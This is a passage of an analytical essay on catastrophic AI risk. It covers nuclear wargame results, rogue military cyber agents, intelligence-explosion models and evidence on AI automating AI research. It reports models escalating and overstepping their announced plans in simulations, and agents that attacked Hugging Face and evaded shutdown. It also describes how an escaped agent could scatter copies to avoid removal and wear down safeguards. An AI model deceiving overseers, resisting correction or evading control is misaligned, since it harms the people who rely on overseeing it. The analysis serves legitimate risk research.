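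| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened or began strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Tactical weapons are smaller and meant for the battlefield, while strategic strikes hit an enemy's homeland. At least one side used tactical weapons in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for games in which both sides threatened nuclear use. All-out war was rarer. Gemini chose it deliberately in one game, and GPT-5.2 reached it in two, both times because the accident rule turned a less extreme choice into the maximum. In one of those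 two games, GPT-5.2 had described its plan as "strictly limited to military targets".

In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 held back and lost every time, using tactical weapons in only 17 percent of them. When the scenario had a time limit, it used them in every game and usually won. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought it was cautious. Claude's minor moves matched what it had announced, which made it look trustworthy, but it then went further than announced in most of its serious moves.

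No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or some degree of surrender. Opponents backed off after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks. The opponent usually escalated too, whereas Schelling's leader hopes that a rival will give way rather than share a risk of disaster.

These results should not be read as a forecast. Every game had a winner, even those that ended in all-out nuclear war, whereas the soot models suggest that a real winner's population might starve. The scenarios also encouraged the players to take risks. One leader had a reputation for unpredictability, and some prompts warned that an opportunity might not come again. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. There were only 21 games, so a few different outcomes would change the percentages substantially. Developers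 have also since replaced all three models.

Payne had no human players in the same games, so his study can't show that people would have been more careful. But he cites an earlier experiment in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. It is unclear why. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Zhao, a Princeton scholar, suggested in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (2026) that models may not understand stakes as people do. A simpler possibility is that the models knew they were playing a game.

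The biggest difference between the games and reality is that a model in real use would be advising someone. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos, but that militaries already use such systems for decision support. Measuring this danger would require testing whether officers who get advice from a model make riskier choices than officers who don't, and Payne's results are a good reason to run that experiment.

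### Attacks on power, water and fuel

An agent might also do great harm by attacking the infrastructure that cities need to survive. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) discuss military AI agents that plan and carry out attacks on computer networks with no human direction. They think this route to catastrophe is more neglected than the nuclear one. Nuclear powers have already said they want to keep AI out of launch decisions. A military robot that escapes control will eventually run out of fuel and ammunition, but software doesn't depend on such supplies.

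Nobody is publicly known to have deployed such an agent. Dubber and Lazar argue that it is feasible using a standard seven-stage model of a cyberattack, from research on the target to the damage itself. They find that AI tools can already do most of the work at every stage except the last, where the attacker has to decide what to do inside an unfamiliar network. In their example, a government orders the agent to disrupt a rival's election. The agent breaks into the electoral commission, learns from stolen documents when the commission will print its voter rolls, and erases the records the day before. A developer would have to combine separate tools and add a reliable planner, which Dubber and Lazar consider far easier than building a superintelligence.

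They expect states to build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these gives a government power over its rivals. The agents would appeal especially to small states that can't afford nuclear weapons. A state could set one up as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates by itself if an enemy destroys the government. Competing states would be tempted to deploy the agents before testing them properly.

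If one of these agents escaped, it could be very hard to remove. It might copy itself to many networks, or split its model into pieces that run on machines in different countries, with spare copies of each piece. Defenders could shut down hundreds of machines without knowing whether they had found them all. In this scenario, people lose control of an agent with 2025-level or slightly better abilities, without an intelligence explosion.

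Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that AI is too brittle to operate without supervision. They reply that computer networks follow fixed rules, which makes them much easier to navigate than a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya, two programs that could not adapt, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. Another objection is that defenders would notice such large files moving. Dubber and Lazar respond that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without anyone noticing in time. They concede that a model scattered across slow connections would lose speed and stealth.

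Dubber and Lazar's claims about current AI ability are not quite consistent. Early in the paper they write that existing models can already carry out autonomous operations at scale, but later they call a reliable planner only a possibility. The attack on Hugging Face makes the earlier claim more believable, because agents planned it without human direction, although the agents didn't spread as Dubber and Lazar fear.

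The argument is weaker on the number of deaths. Dubber and Lazar use a definition of catastrophe that starts at about the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people. That is less than a hundredth of the direct deaths in the smallest nuclear war in the soot models. They don't estimate how many people an infrastructure attack would kill, and there is little precedent on which to base an estimate. NotPetya was extremely expensive but didn't cause mass deaths. When hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours.

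An attack on computers could approach the scale of nuclear war only if it hit many countries at once and kept the power off for months, so that water treatment, hospitals and food supplies failed together. An agent that nobody could remove might manage this by breaking systems again as fast as people repaired them. But manual controls would limit the damage wherever they still existed, because such an attack probably could not stop people from operating a valve by hand.

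Governments have begun to practice for something like this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which RAND asked participants to respond to an AI that had taken control of robots, drones and the control systems for water and power. Participants wanted stronger infrastructure and fast analysis of the AI and its attacks. They also wanted a detailed plan prepared before the crisis, which suggests that they didn't think they could improvise one. An exercise like this can reveal gaps in a government's preparations, but it can't show how likely an AI is to take control, because the organizers assumed that it already had.

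### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

Most accounts of an AI catastrophe describe a sudden event, like the outbreak of a nuclear war. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the *decisive* type of existential risk. For example, a superintelligence might escape control and cause extinction or an irreversible collapse. In the *accumulative* type, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, mass surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption, reinforce one another and slowly weaken a society until a shock that it would once have survived brings it down.

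Suppose that a society has 100 units of resilience, each shock removes 10, and it recovers 8 before the next one. No single shock looks serious, since the society soon recovers most of what it lost. But after 20 shocks and recoveries it has only 60 units left, and a crisis that removes 70 would now destroy it. If it recovered the full 10 each time, it would still have 100. The accumulative type therefore depends on whether societies repair the damage as fast as AI causes it.

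Societies might fail to repair the gradual damage AI causes, because AI that floods a country with convincing lies makes it harder for people to agree that anything is wrong. On the other hand, gradual harm gives people time to pass laws, replace bad systems and vote governments out, which a nuclear war doesn't. Previous technologies have caused plenty of damage without it adding up to a collapse. Kasirzadeh's scenario shows how an accumulative catastrophe could happen, but not how likely it is.

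Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about "gradual disempowerment", in which AI replaces people in so many roles that the economy, culture and government no longer depend on human participation and so have less reason to serve people. Dubber and Lazar object that such accounts show only that a catastrophe is conceivable and give policymakers little to act on. That is a reasonable complaint about the accounts' practical use, but a process can be dangerous even if nobody has described it precisely.

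*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, argues that today's AI threat resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. Comparing the threat to a sudden attack encourages the same all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Nuclear winter is a useful comparison for harm that spreads slowly, through systems that nobody attacked, and reaches countries that took no part. But nuclear winter still begins with a war, so people know when to look for it, while an accumulative catastrophe might not begin with any such event.

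An accumulative catastrophe fits the nuclear model poorly. Premise 3 of the model describes a failure of control over particular agents, which engineers can respond to by shutting something down. In an accumulative catastrophe, every agent might be doing what its operator asked. The closest kind of loss of control is passive, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back.

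### Catastrophe without an agent

The nuclear model's focus on agents may also be too narrow. Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that make their own plans and understand what they would gain from power, but a person could supply both the plans and the understanding, and use an AI only for its dangerous capabilities.

An intelligence agency might have an AI system that is better than any human at hacking and persuasion but never acts on its own initiative. Officials would choose the targets, decide when to strike and when to hide, and decide how to respond to rivals who fight back, and the system would carry out each step. If the officials used it to make other countries dependent on them and then to crush all opposition, nearly everyone else could permanently lose any say over the future. That would be an existential catastrophe on the broader definition, even if most people survived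 and the officials never lost control of the system.

A small precedent is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. It had no understanding of why it was doing this. People had spent years gathering intelligence and deciding what it should do.

The officials and their system together still have everything that Carlsmith requires, so agency has only moved. Where it has moved matters a great deal, because training an AI to have better goals does nothing to stop an operator who has bad ones. A conspiracy of people is also easier to detect than a plan inside a machine, since the people have to exchange messages, move money and keep one another loyal.

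AI differs from a warhead in some ways that also weaken the objection that it poses no new danger because all powerful technologies are dangerous in the wrong hands. One system could help with hacking, weapons research and propaganda, and anyone who obtained a copy could run it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts generally worry about both people weaponizing AI and people losing control of it. In the first case, AI could make biological or chemical weapons easier to create. Advice alone might be enough to help someone who already intended mass murder.

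If capability alone is enough for a catastrophe, premise 1 of the nuclear model becomes stronger, but premise 3 is no longer necessary, because people could cause the catastrophe with AI that they fully control. The argument originally also held that AI might become very capable well before it could plan for itself, so human misuse could cause a catastrophe first. By late 2026 this gap has narrowed a lot, because agents can already pursue a goal for days. A group that wanted to seize power would still have trouble directing thousands of systems by hand, and the obvious solution would be to let agents do the planning. The group would then run the same risk of losing control as everyone else.

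## The singularity argument and the evidence for it

The kind of AI disaster the nuclear model describes could happen with systems not much more capable than those of late 2026. People who hold the singularity model expect AI to surpass that level quickly, because AI systems will take over the work of improving AI. At the leading companies, AI already does much of this work. The best estimates so far suggest that this speeds up research, but not yet by enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people and computers.

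### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In 1965 I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

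Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some test of ability and builds one that scores 110. The second machine builds one that scores 115, and the third builds one that scores 117.5. If the gains keep halving, every machine is better than its maker, but none reaches 120. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) criticises Good on similar grounds, arguing that machines that improve machines may not cause an explosion if ideas become harder to find, or if the work has to wait for something that AI can't speed up.

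### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), broke Good's reasoning into steps that people can check separately. He wrote "AI" for AI at the human level, "AI+" for AI that surpasses most humans, and "AI++" for AI far beyond the human level:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

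"Before too long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades or years, so the argument allows for much slower progress than most people now expect. Each step also holds only if there are no *defeaters*, meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to design better ones.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that if evolution could produce human intelligence, nothing in principle prevents people from producing it too. The premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that many people now expect this within a decade.

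The second premise depends on how people reach human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if further work on it would yield more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, because parents produce human-level intelligence but can't reach a much higher level by having more children. Training larger neural networks on more data has been extendible so far. Even if people first reached human-level AI by a method that wasn't extendible, the AI could help them look for one that was.

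The third premise is the hardest to defend. Chalmers bases it on the *proportionality thesis*, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design one that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the twenty-fifth successor will be more than ten times as intelligent as the first. But if the gains shrink, as with the machines that never reach 120, the process may stall well before AI++.

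It isn't clear that "10 percent more intelligent" means anything. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, point out that the proportionality thesis needs a scale on which it makes sense to multiply. If we can only rank minds, as we rank runners by finishing order, we can't say that one is 10 percent ahead of another. They also defend the thesis against the charge that it is outlandish, arguing that the gains could take years of trial and error and would have to stay proportionate only until AI++ arrived.

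Bales and colleagues think neither side has made a fully convincing case. They add that the argument works for any ability that can be used to improve itself, such as the ability to design and train AI models, and for any other ability that improves along with it. Stated this way, without the word "intelligence", the argument is much easier to test, because companies can measure how well their models do AI research.

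In Nick Bostrom's version of the argument, from *Superintelligence* (2014), the speed of AI progress depends on how much effort goes into improving AI, which he calls "optimization power", and how hard AI is to improve, which he calls "recalcitrance". Progress is fast when the effort is large and the difficulty is low. Bostrom expected rapid improvement after a "crossover", when AI systems would supply most of the effort themselves and every gain in their ability would add to it.

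### What could stop the process

Chalmers divides his defeaters into two kinds. *Situational* defeaters are circumstances such as disasters or resource shortages. *Motivational* defeaters are choices. People might decide not to build more intelligent systems or prevent others from doing so, and the AI systems themselves might not want to build them.

Bales and colleagues observe that a disaster severe enough to end AI progress permanently would probably itself be a global catastrophe. They expect voluntary restraint to be local and temporary, because companies and armies have strong reasons to build better AI before their rivals do, and no world body can enforce a permanent ban.

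The legal scholar Peter Salib has suggested that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control the goals of a more capable successor, which could then threaten its own goals. If he is right, the instrumental convergence thesis is wrong that almost any AI would want to improve itself. But this reluctance would protect people only if the AI could refuse to build a successor. In 2026 AI companies were telling their models to work on the next generation, and the models mostly did.

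### Why there might be no second trial

A superintelligence need not be hostile, so the model needs a further argument to get from superintelligence to existential risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual one. People often specify goals badly, and according to the instrumental convergence thesis, an AI with almost any goal has reason to resist correction. When people eventually notice that the AI is doing something they didn't intend, they try to correct it. If it has become superintelligent by then, it can predict and prevent their attempts.

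Engineers normally make technology safer by fixing it after it fails. OpenAI could shut down its agents after the attack on Hugging Face because the agents left plenty of evidence and couldn't stop the company from acting on it. A system that plans better than its overseers might behave well until they could no longer switch it off. People would then be unable to correct the first failure they noticed, or to try again with what they had learned.

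A fast transition to superintelligence would make this worse. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compares a slow transition with climate change, and a fast one with a 100-degree rise in global temperature in a week. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, worries that bigger jumps between models would leave people no chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful AI. A single misaligned system could also corrupt every system that came after it.

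The claim about goals is probably the weakest part of this argument. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has objected that the consequences of *almost any* goal matter little, because developers won't pick goals at random. Training data, human intentions and technical limits will shape them. Bales and colleagues agree that the argument would be stronger if it dealt with the goals AI systems are likely to have. The attack on Hugging Face provides a little evidence about those goals, since the agents were pursuing high scores.

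Carlsmith's argument that AI could become impossible to correct doesn't require an intelligence explosion. But an explosion would leave less time to notice the problem, and would probably make the gap in ability between the AI and its overseers much wider.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have turned the idea into an equation, adapted from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

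dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ

A is the level of AI software, meaning how much a given amount of computing power can achieve, and dA/dt is how fast that level rises. R is the research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress, but λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises.

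If people do all the research and their number stays the same, progress slows in percentage terms whenever β is above zero. Other industries have usually followed this pattern, needing more and more researchers to keep growing at the same rate.

The result can be different if AI does the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same computers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

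dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Dividing by A shows that the growth rate is c · A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. If β is greater, each doubling takes longer.

A small difference between λ and β has large effects. The table shows how long successive doublings would take for illustrative values of λ−β if the first took one year.

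| λ−β | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 years | 0.76 years | 0.54 years | 7.5 years |
| 0 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| −0.1 | 1.07 years | 1.32 years | 1.87 years | 13.9 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes about 7 percent less time than the last. The endless series of doublings adds up to only about 15 years, so the equation predicts infinitely good software by then. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Something would break the pattern first, such as a physical limit on how efficient software can be. The equation could still describe AI progress well for a while before that.

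*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is the most prominent attempt to put real numbers into the model. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most influential researchers, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They use historical estimates for three areas of AI research, which average a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. If AI did all the research and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

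Continuing the same series gives infinitely good software after about 19 months, only two months after the tenfold speedup, so the model can't be reliable for long beyond that point. The historical estimates are also very uncertain. Acceleration requires λ/β to be above 1, and the 90 percent ranges for two of the three areas include values below 1.

The λ estimate of 1.40 is also odd. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the rate of progress by about 2.6, so each researcher would get more done as their number grew. Ord treats λ as 1 at most. A likely reason for the high figure, which Chan and colleagues mention, is that computing power grew quickly over the same years, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from better hardware. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, each doubling would take slightly longer than the last. On the other hand, most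 of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise the figure.

### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

The singularity model also has a nuclear analogy. In his 2008 essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a Chicago sports field in 1942.

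When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. On December 2, 1942, Fermi's team pulled out the control rods until k reached about 1.0006. Each generation of splits was only about 0.06% larger than the last, but there were so many generations that the reaction doubled about every two minutes. Over 10,000 generations, a k of 1.0006 multiplies the reaction by about 400, while a k of 0.9994 divides it by about the same amount.

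Yudkowsky thinks AI could have a similar threshold. The process fizzles out if each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to slightly less than one further improvement, and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one. Comparing λ with β in the growth model plays roughly the same role as comparing k with 1. So years of unimpressive results from self-improving software are weak evidence that self-improvement will never amount to much.

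This analogy is about how fast a process grows, whereas the nuclear model is about fallible people looking after something dangerous. You could accept either without the other. Yudkowsky's version is also awkward for AI developers, because nobody can calculate the threshold for AI with anything like Fermi's confidence. Fermi understood the physics well enough to calculate the threshold in advance, and his team took measurements as the pile grew.

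Fermi could control his nuclear reactor partly because a small fraction of the neutrons in a reactor appear several seconds late, which slows the reaction. Ord thinks a similar delay will limit any intelligence explosion. He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the *generation time*, a term he takes partly from nuclear chain reactions. An AI has to find an improvement, test it and build it into a new system before that system can start looking for the next one. The usual equation leaves out this delay because it treats progress as continuous.

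Ord proves that if every round of self-improvement takes at least some minimum time, AI can't reach infinite ability in a finite time, however large the improvement in each round. The time per round would have to shrink quickly toward zero, which he thinks is highly unlikely. The largest training runs, for example, can currently take three months or more.

This makes the word "singularity" less apt, but it doesn't remove the danger. If each trip took a month and doubled the AI's ability, twelve trips would multiply it by 4,096 in a year. Ord concludes that when improvements build on one another strongly enough, growth in his model is normally faster than exponential but doesn't reach a mathematical singularity.

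Ord also points out that many of these models don't describe growing intelligence. If A measures efficiency, its growth gives a company more AI researchers of the same quality, which he calls an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". Chan and colleagues concede that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. A real AI could also become more intelligent, so Ord treats the efficiency model as a lower bound. But there is still no good model of how to get from many competent researchers to a mind far beyond ours.

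### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad wrote what Rendall and colleagues consider one of the strongest cases against an intelligence explosion. His paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, circulated in 2022 and appeared in a journal in 2025. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis makes an extraordinary claim about growth and that its defenders haven't offered evidence to match. He gives several reasons to expect growth to slow down:

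- Good ideas become harder to find. The number of researchers needed to double the density of computer chips is about 18 times what it was in the early 1970s.
- A single step that resists improvement can hold back the whole process.
- Hardware faces physical limits.
- Ability often grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. In some fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, linear gains in performance.

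He also examines the two best-known defenses, and finds that Chalmers gives too little support for the proportionality thesis and that Bostrom's reasons for expecting AI to remain easy to improve are unconvincing.

A defender of the singularity argument can accept that ideas become harder to find, since β measures this. In the growth model, the outcome depends on whether the number of AI researchers would grow fast enough to compensate. Chips needed 18 times as many researchers partly because better chips didn't produce new researchers, whereas better AI would. A physical limit matters only if it is close to the human level. If the limit is a thousand times that level, AI could far surpass us without reaching it.

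The complaint about evidence is harder to answer. In 2022, defenders of the singularity argument had few measurements. They now have some, but these are consistent with both an intelligence explosion and a slowdown. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), a paper from November, still lists Thorstad among the critics who find the premises about growth poorly supported.

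### Two meanings of intelligence

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the case for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in different senses. They argue that the word has one meaning in the claim that AI will become more intelligent than people and escape their control, and another in the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal.

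Müller and Cannon accept that the orthogonality thesis may be true of *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. But they think that only a system with *general* intelligence could threaten humanity, and that general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them. Such a system could ask whether covering the planet with data centers was worth doing. It would look for rationally and ethically coherent goals, so it might not keep a terrible one. If they are right, no single meaning of "intelligence" makes both parts of the argument true.

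This would be a serious problem if a system had to be able to question its goals before it could defeat us, but it probably doesn't have to. To resist people, an AI would need to be much better than they are at instrumental skills such as planning, hacking and persuasion. Bales and colleagues add that many people in history could reflect on their goals and still threatened large parts of humanity.

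The agents that attacked Hugging Face had judged the attack unethical, so the ability to make moral judgments evidently didn't guarantee that they would act on them. Müller and Cannon could reply that the agents were far from superintelligent, and that a more intelligent mind would take its own conclusions more seriously. That may be true, but relying on it would be risky.

### How much AI research AI does

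In 2009 the main scientific society for AI convened a panel on the field's long-term future. According to Yampolskiy, its members reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who organized the panel, later co-wrote the 2026 paper with Chan and colleagues arguing that policymakers should urgently prepare for such an explosion.

The main change is that AI started to do AI research. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80 percent by May 2026. Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also uses an R&D Automation Index to estimate how much of its AI research Claude leads under high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

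The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Anthropic also checked whether the pace had increased and found no sustained doubling. Because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, the 26 percent could be too high or too low.

In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Computing power is scarce, so OpenAI must think the agents are worth using it on. But the share may have started close to zero, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small compared with what goes to staff and experiments.

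Estimates of how much faster researchers work with AI vary widely. In a METR survey, technical workers put their gains at between 1.4 and 2 times, while Anthropic's researchers put theirs at about four times. Lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the experiment is still a good reason to distrust surveys.

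AI is also getting better at deciding what to try next in research. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. An automated system has also written a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conferences.

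AI's record is less impressive on messy, practical problems. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days. In *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This is a useful corrective to the coding charts, because a research project can fail at its hardest step no matter how quickly AI does the rest.

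Chan and colleagues expect the weaknesses to shrink. The length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this continued, by mid-2028 AI could handle research projects that take people several months. They rightly call this extrapolation tentative, since it extends a short trend to projects much longer than those tested.

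### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure the feedback directly. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. Their answer depends on how much each improvement in AI raises the productivity of AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many different tests. Historically, models have gained one point for roughly every 15 percent improvement in their algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues also assume that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually improves the algorithms by the same percentage. The loop then sustains itself if one extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive, because the extra research is enough to produce the next point.

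To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers. If Anthropic's researchers had become four times as productive since then, the gain would be about 9 percent per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. On these numbers, the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself.

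The result is less certain than it looks. The 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became more useful, so the most recent points may be worth more. The threshold also depends on the assumption about research effort, for which Cunningham and colleagues use 1 and Chan and colleagues use historical estimates of a similar quantity, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. At 1.9, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and the existing gains might exceed it. Both groups agree that nobody will know much more until the companies publish how they divide their research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents.

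### Compute, bottlenecks and growth spurts

If AI could do expert-level research, a company would have no shortage of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, although the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

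These researchers would all need computers for their experiments. In 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments and other work that never became part of a released model. If useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an explosion. But researchers can sometimes predict how a large model will behave from tests on very small ones, and AI might get better at this. Chan and colleagues consider the question open.

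AI also speeds up some parts of research more than others, which could cause a temporary spurt of progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the total needed would only halve, and further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues think spurts like this are very likely. Someone who saw the first half of one could easily mistake it for an intelligence explosion.

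Better AI can relieve some of these shortages by bringing in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. This loop is slower because it requires building factories and power stations, and local opposition can block construction. In the first three months of 2026, developers canceled at least 20 American data center projects after such opposition.

In August 2025, before most of this evidence was available, AI experts gave a median 20 percent chance that AI development, measured by the growth of effective computing power, would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave 8 percent. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts don't necessarily conflict, since an AI could build its successor without doing it any faster than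 people do.

Cunningham and colleagues think any near-term acceleration is most likely to be narrow. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and more slowly where it needs taste or experience of the physical world. This wouldn't produce the superintelligence of the singularity model, but it could still be dangerous, because AI can practice breaking into computers and check the results by itself. An AI might outplan its overseers on a computer network long before it could do so everywhere else.

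## Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

Premise 5 of the nuclear model, that nuclear weapons are the right guide to the risk from AI, needs its own defense. Critics usually attack it by listing ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Most of these differences are real, but many only make nuclear policy hard to copy, and a few would make AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The difference that most weakens the premise is that an AI agent can work against the people trying to control it.

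### A bomb doesn't plan

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Lawfare quotes the line in a critical review. Soares gives the reasoning in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He calls AI models "grown rather than crafted" because developers run a training process and then find out what it has produced, rather than writing a model's behavior line by line.

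Soares's main analogy is with evolution. A taste for sugar and fat led early humans to eat well, but once people could make fast food, the same taste made them unhealthy. He expects an AI's helpfulness to break down in a similar way as the AI becomes more capable. The AI would then have a plan of its own, unlike a warhead. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that a superintelligence could copy itself everywhere, so people could no longer switch it off.

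Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* draws the same contrast using a major Cold War fear, a doomsday device that somebody might trigger by accident. Even that device would have been a crude object without a will. Nuclear security means controlling people through locks, treaties and chains of command. AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit those people.

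Suppose that three independent safeguards in a hypothetical system each miss a random fault one time in 100. A fault will get past all three about once in a million times. Now suppose an agent can try each safeguard 100 times, with a 1 percent chance of success per try, and keeps whatever progress it makes. It gets past a given safeguard with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, and past all three about 25 percent of the time. Having several sources of data worked well for NORAD in 1979 partly because the problem was an accidental fault, not an agent trying to get around them.

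This calculation does not assume superintelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from superintelligent but still found a new way out within days of OpenAI closing the old ones. However, repeated attempts take time and leave traces. If staff stop the agent after ten tries at each safeguard, its chance of getting past all three falls to about one in 1,100.

The objection doesn't defeat the nuclear model for agents that people can still catch. The history of false alarms is a decent guide to how organizations misread warnings about such agents, but a poor guide to an AI that hides its attempts, because the false alarm at NORAD came from a faulty chip and involved no deliberate deception.

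Physicists also understood the bomb better than anyone understands a large AI model. Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they calculated whether it could. Their report, which Bostrom quotes, found it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. *10 obvious reasons that the danger from AGI is way more serious*, an unsigned online list, uses this example but overstates the scientists' certainty, saying they correctly concluded that it couldn't happen. Still, they had an equation to check, and AI developers have nothing like it for predicting a model's goals.

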